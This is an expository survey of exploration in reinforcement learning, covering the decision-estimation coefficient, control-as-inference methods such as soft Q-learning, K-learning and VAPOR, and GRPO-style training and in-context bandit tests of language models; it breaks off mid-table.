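$$\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma}(\mathcal{M}, \hat{M}) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\left[\, f^{M}(\pi_M) - f^{M}(\pi) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(\pi), \hat{M}(\pi)\big) \right]$$

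The agent chooses the probabilities p with which it picks each policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true model M. The first two terms in the brackets are the agent's regret if M is true. The last term uses the squared Hellinger distance to measure how differently M and M̂ predict the rewards and observations under π. The weight γ, which is not a discount factor here, sets how much regret the agent will accept to expose an error in M̂.

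The opponent tries to pick a model in which the agent does badly, but loses points if the agent's policy would produce data that contradict the estimate M̂. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose its policies so that any model with high regret would also produce data that clearly contradict M̂.

The regret bound follows almost directly. In each round, the definition implies that the expected regret is at most the coefficient plus γ times the estimator's error on the policy the agent uses. If the coefficient never exceeds some number D_γ, adding up over T rounds gives

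$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le T\,D_{\gamma} + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{Est}_T$$

where Est_T is the estimator's total expected error. A better estimator therefore improves the bound without any change to the rule for acting.

A two-armed bandit shows how the rule works. Suppose the average rewards can be any two numbers, and we use the squared error in the predicted average as the distance. If the estimates are 0.6 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second, the agent's best probabilities satisfy

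$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} - \frac{p_2}{p_1} = 4\gamma(0.6 - 0.5)$$

With γ = 10, the agent chooses the second arm about 19 percent of the time, and with γ = 100, about 2.4 percent. If the estimates were equal, it would choose each arm half the time. The coefficient is 1/(4γ) for any two estimates. Over 10,000 rounds with a total squared error of 5, the best γ is about 22, and the expected regret is at most about 224.

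Certainty equivalence would always choose the first arm. The opponent could then make the second arm as good as it liked without penalty, because the agent would never collect data that could contradict its estimate. Under that rule, the quantity in the definition has no finite bound. If a newspaper reported the results of both arms every day, however, the opponent would be penalized for errors about either arm. The agent could then always choose the arm that looks best, and the quantity would be at most 1/(2γ). The same formula thus covers a case where inference and control separate completely and one where they do not.

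The rule resembles information-directed sampling, except that the agent needs only an estimator whose total error stays small, not a prior. This is still demanding, because the estimator must predict well on whatever data the agent's changing policies produce. A guarantee that holds only for independent examples from one fixed distribution would not be enough.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret for any algorithm, using a version of the coefficient restricted to models close to the estimate. Every algorithm therefore faces the trade-off between regret and information, although the upper and lower bounds do not always match. The bounds do not limit computing time, and finding the best probabilities can be very hard when there are many possible policies and models, even if the agent has a good estimator.

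## Does treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference solve the problem?

Even with a good estimate of its environment, an agent can find it very hard to compute which actions to take. Statisticians and computer scientists have many ways to approximate solutions to hard inference problems, so researchers have tried to recast the choice of actions as an inference problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account of this approach, known as "RL as inference" or "control as inference". The idea goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system can also solve a control problem.

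### Turning rewards into probabilities

Inference starts from something observed, so Levine adds an imaginary observation to each step. The variable O_t is 1 if step t was "optimal" and 0 if it was not. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The engineer chooses the number α, called the "temperature". A probability can't exceed 1, so every reward has to be zero or negative. The engineer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to work out which actions it probably took.

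If actions have predictable effects and no action is more likely than another beforehand, the posterior probability of a possible trajectory τ is

$$p(\tau \mid O_1 = \cdots = O_T = 1) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to its goal, with total rewards of −1 and −2. The better route has a posterior probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1 and 99.995 percent at a temperature of 0.1. In the limit of zero temperature, the robot always takes the better route, as in ordinary control.

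To get a probability for each action, the agent works backwards from the last step, as it would with the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

The only change from the usual equation is that a "soft" maximum replaces the ordinary one. With the two routes and a temperature of 1, the soft maximum of −1 and −2 is about −0.69. This is the robot's expected reward of −1.27 plus 0.58, which is the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. In general, the agent maximizes

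$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where 𝓗 is the entropy. Researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Soft Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the Q-values above from experience.

Chance makes the inference go wrong. Suppose a safe action always costs 1, while a risky one costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability. With a temperature of 1, exact inference gives the risky action a value of

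$$\ln\left(0.5\,e^{0} + 0.5\,e^{-10}\right) \approx -0.69$$

This is better than −1, so the agent prefers the risky action even though its average reward is −5. The agent has assumed that the step was optimal, which is strong evidence that the risky action turned out well. Levine explains that such an agent acts as if it could influence chance, and Rawat calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model". The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and look for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the posterior. The value of the risky action then becomes its average, −5, and the entropy term remains.

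### What the method is good for

Levine presents the framework mainly as a tool for designing algorithms. Suppose a four-legged robot earns reward for speed in any direction. Standard reinforcement learning teaches it to run in one arbitrary direction, while maximum entropy reinforcement learning teaches it to run in all directions equally often. This gives engineers a better starting point if they later want the robot to run in a particular direction. Researchers also use the model in reverse, to infer from recordings of people's behaviour what rewards they seem to be pursuing. The model suits this purpose because it treats imperfect behaviour as unlikely rather than impossible.

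A policy that earns high rewards despite a lot of randomness in its actions should also cope better with unexpected disturbances. Levine cites robot experiments that support this but notes that a detailed theory was lacking. The best-known algorithm from this line of work is soft actor-critic. The soft maximum is hard to compute for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, so soft actor-critic trains a second network to choose actions. Blumenthal and colleagues describe it as an established method that newer algorithms build on.

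These successes come from tasks where useful information is easy to reach. A running robot gets a reward at every step, so small random changes in its movements soon show which ones make it faster. Soft Q-learning works well here because it keeps trying actions that look almost as good as the best one and rarely tries those that look bad. O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that such algorithms can perform extremely well when exploration is not the bottleneck, and add that they are often easy to implement and to combine with neural networks.

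### What the inference leaves out

They object that the agent infers nothing about its environment. Suppose the familiar restaurant serves good lunches 60 percent of the time, and a new one has an estimated rate of 50 percent. With a temperature of 0.1, soft Q-learning chooses the new restaurant about 27 percent of the time. It would do the same if that restaurant had already served 500 good lunches in 1,000 visits. Yet, assuming a uniform prior, the posterior probability that it is better than the familiar one is 40 percent in the first case and practically zero in the second. The framework's "posterior" depends only on the estimated rewards, not on how certain those estimates are.

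The earlier problem with one unknown action shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the other N − 2 actions are distractors that give slightly less than 1.

The Bayes-optimal policy tries action 2 immediately. Its regret is 0 if the reward for action 2 is 2, and 3 if the reward is −2, so its expected regret is the average, 1.5.

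Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 2 because, on average, it takes action 1 once before trying action 2. If action 2 has a reward of 2, taking action 1 first adds 1 to the regret. If action 2 has a reward of −2, taking action 1 first adds no regret, but trying action 2 adds 3. The number of distractors doesn't affect the regret. Distractors are not the best action in either environment, so Thompson sampling never takes them.

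Soft Q-learning uses the expected reward of action 2, which is 0 before the agent has tried it. Let β be 1/α, the inverse of the temperature. Treating the distractors as if they paid exactly 1, the probability of choosing action 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{\beta}}$$

The agent therefore takes other actions about (N − 1)e^β times before it tries action 2. Each of these rounds costs about 1 if action 2 pays 2, and almost nothing if it pays −2. Even if the agent acted perfectly after the trial, its expected regret would be about

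$$1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(N-1)e^{\beta}$$

| Method | Expected regret with 10 actions | Expected regret with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 | 2 |
| Soft Q-learning, β close to 0 | 6 | 51 |
| Soft Q-learning, β = 1 | 13.7 | 136 |
| Soft Q-learning, β = 5 | 669 | 7,348 |

Each distractor attracts a share of the choices, although the agent already knows its reward. Lowering β makes the agent more random, but at best it chooses action 2 once in N rounds on average. Raising β makes it favour the actions with higher estimates, so it avoids action 2, the only one it could learn from. An engineer could solve this problem by starting the estimate for action 2 at 2 instead of 0, but the framework itself doesn't supply this optimism about an uncertain action.

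### K-learning

O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the framework by including uncertainty in the values that the agent exponentiates. Their method, K-learning, comes from O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. In a bandit, it replaces the expected reward of an action with

$$K(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\mu_a}\right]$$

where μ_a is the action's true average reward and the expectation is over the agent's posterior. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βK(a)). For an action with a known reward, K is simply that reward. For the unknown action, with β = 10, it is

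$$\frac{1}{10}\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{20} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-20}\right) \approx 1.93$$

With 100 actions, K-learning then chooses the unknown action about 99 percent of the time, whereas soft Q-learning with the same β chooses it about once in 2.2 million rounds. Once the agent has tried the unknown action, K equals that action's true reward, and the agent can take the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues report an expected regret of at most 2.2 for K-learning on this problem.

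The formula for K has the same form as the calculation that led an agent using exact inference to take bad gambles, but it averages over the agent's epistemic uncertainty instead of over chance outcomes. The risky action from the earlier example loses 5 on average every time the agent takes it, whereas trying an action with an unknown but fixed reward reveals the reward, and the agent's optimism about it disappears. It can therefore make sense to seek out epistemic uncertainty even when seeking out chance would be foolish.

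In an MDP, the exact values are too hard to compute, so K-learning solves a soft Bellman equation with a bonus:

$$K(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \frac{\sigma^2\beta}{2\,n(s,a)} + \sum_{s'}\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{K}(s')$$

Here r̂ and p̂ are the posterior averages of the reward and the transition probabilities, and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The constant σ covers uncertainty about both rewards and transitions, and V^K is the soft maximum of K over the actions. K-learning differs from soft Q-learning because it adds a bonus that shrinks with experience and sets β by a schedule instead of leaving it to the engineer.

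O'Donoghue and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the difference between K-learning's action probabilities and the true posterior probabilities that each action is best. Their measure of this difference would be infinite if K-learning gave zero probability to an action that might be best, so the agent will eventually try every such action.

### An optimal action and an optimal path

In a problem with many steps, knowing how likely each action is to be optimal is not enough. Tarbouriech and colleagues show this with a chain of states. Suppose the chain has 20 states and each episode starts in the first. In every state but the last, the agent can move right for a tiny penalty, or leave the chain for the rest of the episode with no penalty. The reward in the last state is fixed and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the agent learns which only by getting there.

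| Method | Chance of moving right in the first state | Chance of moving right in later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Soft Q-learning | 50% | 50% | About 524,000 |
| Drawing a possibly optimal action afresh in each state | 50% | 50% | About 524,000 |

The Bayes-optimal agent goes to the end in the first episode. The trip loses almost no reward on average, and if the last state gives a reward of 1, the agent can collect it in every later episode. A Thompson sampling agent randomly assumes at the start of each episode that the last state gives either 1 or −1, so it goes to the end half the time and takes two episodes on average to get there.

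Soft Q-learning values both actions at about zero because the last state's expected reward is zero. It therefore chooses at random in all 19 states, which is called dithering, and all 19 choices go right only once in 2¹⁹ episodes on average. Reaching the end requires deep exploration, a coordinated series of actions that leads to a distant state the agent needs to learn about.

The figure for soft Q-learning assumes that an agent that has left the row still chooses between two actions at every remaining step, even though neither has any effect. If it had no more choices after leaving, there would be only 20 possible trajectories, all with a total expected reward close to zero. The framework would give each about the same probability, so soft Q-learning would reach the end about once in 20 episodes. How soft Q-learning explores thus depends on how many choices each path offers, whether or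 not the agent can learn anything from them.

The last method in the table uses true posterior probabilities but does no better. It chooses each action with the probability that the action is optimal in the current state. Suppose the agent has reached the tenth state. If the last state's reward is −1, the best action now is to leave, so leaving has a 50 percent probability of being optimal. But in that environment, an optimal agent would have left in the first state. Moving right nine times and then leaving is not optimal in either environment.

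Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the posterior probability that the optimal policy comes to a state and takes a particular action there. Let P_l(s, a) be this probability for state s and action a at step l. In the chain, it is 0.5 for leaving in the first state, 0.5 for moving right in any state, and 0 for leaving in any later state. The agent gets a policy from these numbers by dividing by their total in each state:

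$$\pi_l(s,a) = \frac{P_l(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} P_l(s,a')}$$

In the tenth state, the probability of moving right is 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. The agent reached this state by assuming that the last state gives a reward of 1, and it continues to act on that assumption.

This quantity connects inference with control. It is a posterior probability, so the agent can in principle calculate it from its data by Bayes' rule. If the transition probabilities are known, it is also an occupancy measure, so it describes a policy the agent can carry out. Tarbouriech and colleagues show that it equals the expected frequency with which Thompson sampling visits each state-action pair. They also prove that the policy it describes explores efficiently.

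Even this inference does not measure the value of information. In the chain, the policy needs two episodes on average, while the Bayes-optimal policy needs one. Like Thompson sampling, the policy also never takes an action that can't be the best, even if that action would reveal which one is.

### VAPOR

The exact probabilities are usually intractable, because many paths can lead to the same state and the agent has to consider which of them might be optimal in each possible environment. Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate the probabilities with VAPOR, short for "variational approximation of the posterior probability of optimality in RL".

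Suppose the agent were told that the optimal policy takes a certain action in a certain state. This would be a reason to expect a higher reward there. If σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward and P is the probability it had given to what it was told, the increase is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln P}$$

With σ = 0.5, for instance, the increase is at most about 0.59 if P was 0.5 and about 1.07 if P was 0.1. VAPOR adds this upper limit to the expected reward as a bonus and looks for the best occupancy measure λ:

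$$\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_{l,s,a}\lambda_l(s,a)\left[\hat{r}_l(s,a) + \sigma_l(s,a)\sqrt{-2\ln\lambda_l(s,a)}\right]$$

VAPOR is optimistic because the maximum of its objective is at least as high as the total reward the agent would expect if it knew the optimal policy. The objective is concave, so a standard optimizer can find this maximum efficiently. The bonus also acts like the entropy term in soft Q-learning, since it is larger for state-action pairs that the policy seldom visits, but it is zero for any action whose reward is known.

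In the problem with one unknown action, σ is 2 for that action and zero for the rest. VAPOR chooses the unknown action about 44 percent of the time and action 1 otherwise. Its expected regret is about 2.14, however many distractors there are. In the chain, VAPOR goes right at every step and reaches the end in the first episode.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, VAPOR uses their posterior averages and increases σ to compensate. On average over environments drawn from the prior, its regret over T steps is then at most of the order of

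$$L\sqrt{SAT}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of steps in an episode, A is the number of actions and S counts the states at each step separately. This is within a factor of √L of the best possible. It equals the best bounds known in 2023 for Thompson sampling and K-learning under the same assumptions. Those assumptions include average rewards between 0 and 1, with independent priors, and a standard type of prior over the transitions.

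### Tests on DeepSea and Atari

DeepSea is a test designed to require deep exploration. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid. At each step it falls one row and moves one column to the left or right. The only positive reward is at the bottom right, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that has never found the reward learns to go left. In a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in a million episodes.

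In experiments by O'Donoghue and colleagues, Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on larger grids, while soft Q-learning did not. This was true whether the agents stored a separate value for each state or used small neural networks. The researchers had tuned soft Q-learning's temperature for DeepSea, and they believe the resulting randomness made it worse on some easy tasks with more actions. K-learning did worse than a method based on Thompson sampling when the size of the rewards varied between tasks, because its temperature needs adjusting to that size.

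Tarbouriech and colleagues then compared VAPOR with Thompson sampling, K-learning and a method that explores by adding random noise to its estimates. VAPOR needed the fewest episodes as the grid grew.

Its optimization problem grows with the number of states, and a video game has far too many. For 57 Atari games, the researchers used VAPOR-lite, a simpler version that trains a neural network. It adds a reward bonus for uncertainty and encourages randomness only among actions whose value is uncertain. They added it to a standard agent and measured the median score across the games, relative to human players. The new agent reached the standard agent's highest score in about half as many frames of play. It needed about two-thirds as many frames as the standard agent with a fixed entropy bonus. The amount of computation was essentially the same.

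These 2023 results show an improvement over two versions of one agent, not over the best Atari methods of the time. Tarbouriech and colleagues credit the gain to deep exploration. The DeepSea results make that plausible, but we can't tell from a median over 57 games how much of the gain came from games that are hard to explore.

### Later work

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, keep the optimality variables and add a second variable that represents whether the agent is uncertain. This leads to a new reward for each state and action:

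$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = (1 - u)\,\hat{r}(s,a) + u\,E(s,a)$$

E is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and u is E divided by its maximum. Earlier methods add a bonus to the estimated reward, which can mislead the agent if the estimate is bad. This method gives the estimate little weight until the agent has enough data. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, the estimated reward has no weight after one visit and 90 percent of the weight after 100.

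Ma and Lee proved that regret over T steps with discount factor γ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^{2}A}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. S is now simply the number of states. Unlike VAPOR's bound, this one holds with high probability in every environment, not just on average over a prior. It matches the best possible rate once T is at least S³A/(1 − γ). With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that means 20,000 steps for 10 states and 20 million for 100 states. The algorithm also did better than the alternatives in tests with rare rewards and long horizons. Still, the optimality variables do not determine how to measure uncertainty. Ma and Lee have to choose that measure themselves.

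Another way to avoid dithering is to infer a whole policy at once. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) gives each deterministic policy a probability that increases with its expected total reward. An agent that draws one policy and follows it makes consistent choices, whereas soft Q-learning makes a new random choice at every step. The two approaches can coincide when there is only one step but can differ when an agent returns to the same state. But committing to a policy does not by itself direct exploration. If the agent ranks policies only by expected reward, the policy that goes to the end of the chain still looks no better than those that leave early.

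### A dispute over words or performance?

Part of the dispute is about what "inference" means. Levine's calculations are correct for the model with imaginary observations, and the tutorial does not present the result as a posterior over unknown environments. Rawat describes this kind of inference as "computation, not statistical inference". Blumenthal and colleagues, who use the framework, call maximum entropy a "postulate" because no deeper principle requires a reward-maximizing agent to maximize entropy as well. O'Donoghue and colleagues worry that words such as "posterior" and "optimality" lead readers to think the framework solves the Bayesian problem. More careful wording would settle this part of the dispute without changing any algorithm.

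The other part concerns exploration, where the choice of algorithm matters. Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy" among the framework's benefits, and Blumenthal and colleagues present the entropy bonus as a more principled way to explore than occasionally taking a random action. The bonus can help by stopping a policy from settling on one action too early. But it does not direct the agent towards what it doesn't know, and in DeepSea that direction can make the difference between learning quickly and hardly learning at all. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, presents the framework as the basis of several algorithms but notes that exploration requires additional machinery, and refers readers to VAPOR. For the same reason, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) extends planning as inference with terms that reward gaining information.

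An engineer has to judge whether random variation in the agent's actions will lead it to informative states soon enough. It often will for a robot that gets a reward at every step, so soft actor-critic is a reasonable choice in that case. When the reward comes only after a long and specific series of actions, the agent needs to track its uncertainty.

O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was already an inference problem before anyone recast it as one. The exact solution is to plan over belief states, and an agent can apply Levine's framework to that larger problem and still account for the value of information. *VariBASed* (2026) combines belief-state planning with Levine's framework, using a neural network to approximate the posterior over environments.

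## Does the dilemma remain when the learner is a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. These transitions are deterministic and known, so the model only has to learn which texts earn a reward.

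During training, rewards change a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its token probabilities. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model can still learn within a single conversation or task because each new token depends on all the text before it.

### Learning from a group of answers

Developers often train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs that have to pass tests. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model first samples several answers to the same question. A checker then gives each answer a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Finally, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, using a formula that Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) give in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*:

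$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The result is the answer's "advantage". Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

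If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16 answers. If it solves the problem 0.01 percent of the time, the chance is 0.16 percent, and the first success takes 10,000 answers on average.

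What the model can discover therefore depends on what it does before this training starts. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular 20-token answer would come up once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, makes sensible answers vastly more likely. It acts as a prior over answers instead of environments. If the model uses some method 1 percent of the time, that number doesn't show whether pretraining provided little evidence about the method or good evidence against it.

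Succeeding on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It solves the problem about 0.004 percent of the time and learns nothing from almost every group of 16 answers. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it solves the long problem 12 percent of the time, and 87 percent of groups contain a correct answer. Yang and colleagues therefore count curriculum learning, or choosing the order of the training problems, as a method of exploration.

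### How training narrows its own data

Wrong answers during training use computing time, but no user has to rely on them. Developers could in principle treat training as pure exploration and care only about the final model. However, GRPO collects its data with the policy it is improving, so whatever it reinforces becomes more common in later data.

Suppose two methods solve a problem. The model uses the first in 50 percent of its answers and the second in 5 percent, and its other answers are wrong. Correct answers get the same advantage whichever method they use, but the first method gets it ten times as often, so its lead grows. The second method is also missing from 44 percent of groups, and in those groups the first method becomes more likely, usually at the expense of the second. As the second method becomes rarer, the model gets less evidence that it works, much as a greedy policy gets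 no more evidence about an arm it has stopped choosing.

Researchers track this narrowing with the policy's entropy, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99 and 1 percent. A sharp fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse. Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, attribute it to the training objective, which keeps amplifying the most likely successful answers and so makes rarer but equally valid ones even less likely.

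### Does training find new solutions?

A fall in entropy need not be bad, since a model that always gives the right answer also has low entropy. To see whether training has cost the model some of its range, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

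and researchers average this over many problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30 percent of the time and the second 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves them 90 and 0.1 percent of the time. Its pass@1 has risen from 17.5 to 45 percent, but its pass@32 has fallen from 90 to 52 percent.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that something like this happens in practice. The models they tested did better than their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) when each had one attempt. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and eventually the base models did better. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions the base models could already produce.

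Two papers from 2026 allow a partial check. The table gives average percentages over six sets of maths problems. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from the results of Yeo and colleagues.

| Starting model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 37.6 | 57.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2 | 47.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
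| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3 | 49.4 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.7 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.8 | 26.8 | 54.7 | 52.2 |

Training always improved pass@1, while pass@32 hardly changed or fell. This supports the finding that the advantage from training shrinks as k grows, but not a general claim that base models are ahead at k = 32. The differences in pass@32 are also small. Some test sets contain only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on those sets by 3.3 points.

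When k is very large, a base model may catch up partly by luck rather than by a method worth reinforcing. Several of these tests draw on the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

A pretrained prior also doesn't restrict a model to solutions that people have already written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. We can't tell from such successes how much reinforcement learning contributed.

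### Three ways to keep alternatives alive

Li and colleagues change how much credit each answer gets. Their method, ProGRPO, measures the model's confidence in an answer by its average probability for the least certain fifth of the tokens. It then adjusts the advantage to

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \alpha\,(c_{\text{question}} - c_{\text{answer } i})$$

where c is the confidence and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5, the confidence in the question's own wording is 0.5, and two correct answers both have an advantage of 1. If the model's confidence is 0.8 in one answer and 0.3 in the other, their advantages become 0.85 and 1.10, so the less familiar solution gets more credit. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average pass@1 to 43.3 percent and pass@32 to 68.5 percent, well above both GRPO and the starting model.

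Yeo and colleagues instead redistribute credit among the tokens within each answer. They first ran an experiment on 20 moderately difficult problems for each of two models. They cut off correct and incorrect answers just before a passage where the model's entropy was high or low, and had the model continue 64 times from each cut.

| Original answer of Qwen3-4B-Base | Success when restarted at low entropy | Success when restarted at high entropy |
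|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Incorrect | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Successes that passed through an uncertain choice were hard to repeat, and failures were easier to escape at points where the model was still uncertain. The method that Yeo and colleagues built on this, EAPO, reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when an answer succeeds and penalizes confident choices more strongly when it fails. If h is a token's entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method multiplies the token's share of the advantage by a weight proportional to

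$$e^{\kappa h}\ \text{after a success}, \qquad e^{-\kappa h}\ \text{after a failure}$$

When κ = 1 and half of an answer's tokens are uncertain (h = 1) and half are confident (h = 0), the uncertain tokens of a correct answer get 1.46 times the usual credit and the confident ones get 0.54 times. In a wrong answer, the two weights are swapped. EAPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average pass@32 from 54.7 percent to 65.6 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 52.2 percent.

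Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of answers instead of single ones. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by the diversity of its strategies, and a second language model judges which answers share a strategy. Each answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. Suppose a model gives four answers. Three use the same strategy, and two of those are correct. The fourth tries a new strategy and is wrong. If the sets are all the possible pairs, and diversity is the number of strategies divided by the number of answers, the wrong answer with the familiar strategy has an advantage of −0.17. The one with the new strategy has an advantage of 0, so the model isn't penalized for trying it. Orney and colleagues report gains in pass@k of up to 20 percent on maths tests.

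With these changes, training can raise both pass@1 and pass@32, so training on checkable answers does not have to cause the loss of range seen after GRPO. The loss could still appear at much larger values of k. None of the three methods helps when every answer in a group fails. ProGRPO leaves the advantages at zero, EAPO multiplies zero by a weight, and Poly-EPO gives every set a score of zero. The methods preserve alternatives that the model already produces, but a model that never produces a successful answer still needs easier problems, more attempts or some other source of information.

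### Bandits in a conversation

After training, a model can explore only through its actions in a conversation or task. The text so far contains its past actions and their results, so a good enough model could in principle infer a posterior from it and use that to plan. Researchers have tested how close models come to this by describing a bandit in words and asking them which arm to pull next.

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly failed to explore adequately. The exception was GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step and got a summary of each arm's results instead of a raw list. The wording of the instructions also mattered. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), Sasso, Conserva and colleagues told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximize reward either by pulling the best arm or by finding out which arm was best. The models often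 settled early on an inferior arm when told to pull the best one. When told to find out which was best, GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four, but it still struggled when two arms differed by only 0.2. All these models are now several generations old.

Training on bandits lowers regret but can make a model greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits with five arms and 50 pulls, then tested the models over 300 pulls. In one version, they rewarded the model whenever it chose the same arm as a UCB algorithm. The table compares this version of the larger model with the original model and two standard algorithms.

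| Policy | Average reward | Pulls of the best arm | Runs with no pull of the best arm after pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The trained model earned slightly more than the algorithm it was copying, but it gave up on the best arm in six of 64 runs, compared with three for UCB. That difference is too small to be sure of on its own. But the model's written reasoning points to a cause. UCB's bonus for an arm depends on the total number of pulls t as well as the arm's own pulls N, but the model had settled on a similar formula without t:

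$$\text{UCB: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{Model: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N+1)}{N}}$$

For an arm with four pulls, the UCB bonus grows from 0.49 after 50 rounds to 0.60 after 300, so the algorithm may eventually try the arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.32 until it pulls the arm again. Chen and colleagues suggest that picking the arm with the best average was an easy way for the model to match UCB, because UCB usually picks that arm too late in a run. Rewards from 50-pull runs also did little to train the model to keep an arm in consideration as late as pull 300.

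### When the names of the options matter

A UCB algorithm takes only numbers as input, while a language model also processes words, which bring in expectations from pretraining. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three arms whose rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25. In one condition, the arms had random names such as "f4tjo5". In another, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either in the correct order or with the best and worst swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always pulling the best arm) to 1 (always pulling the worst).

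| Policy | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
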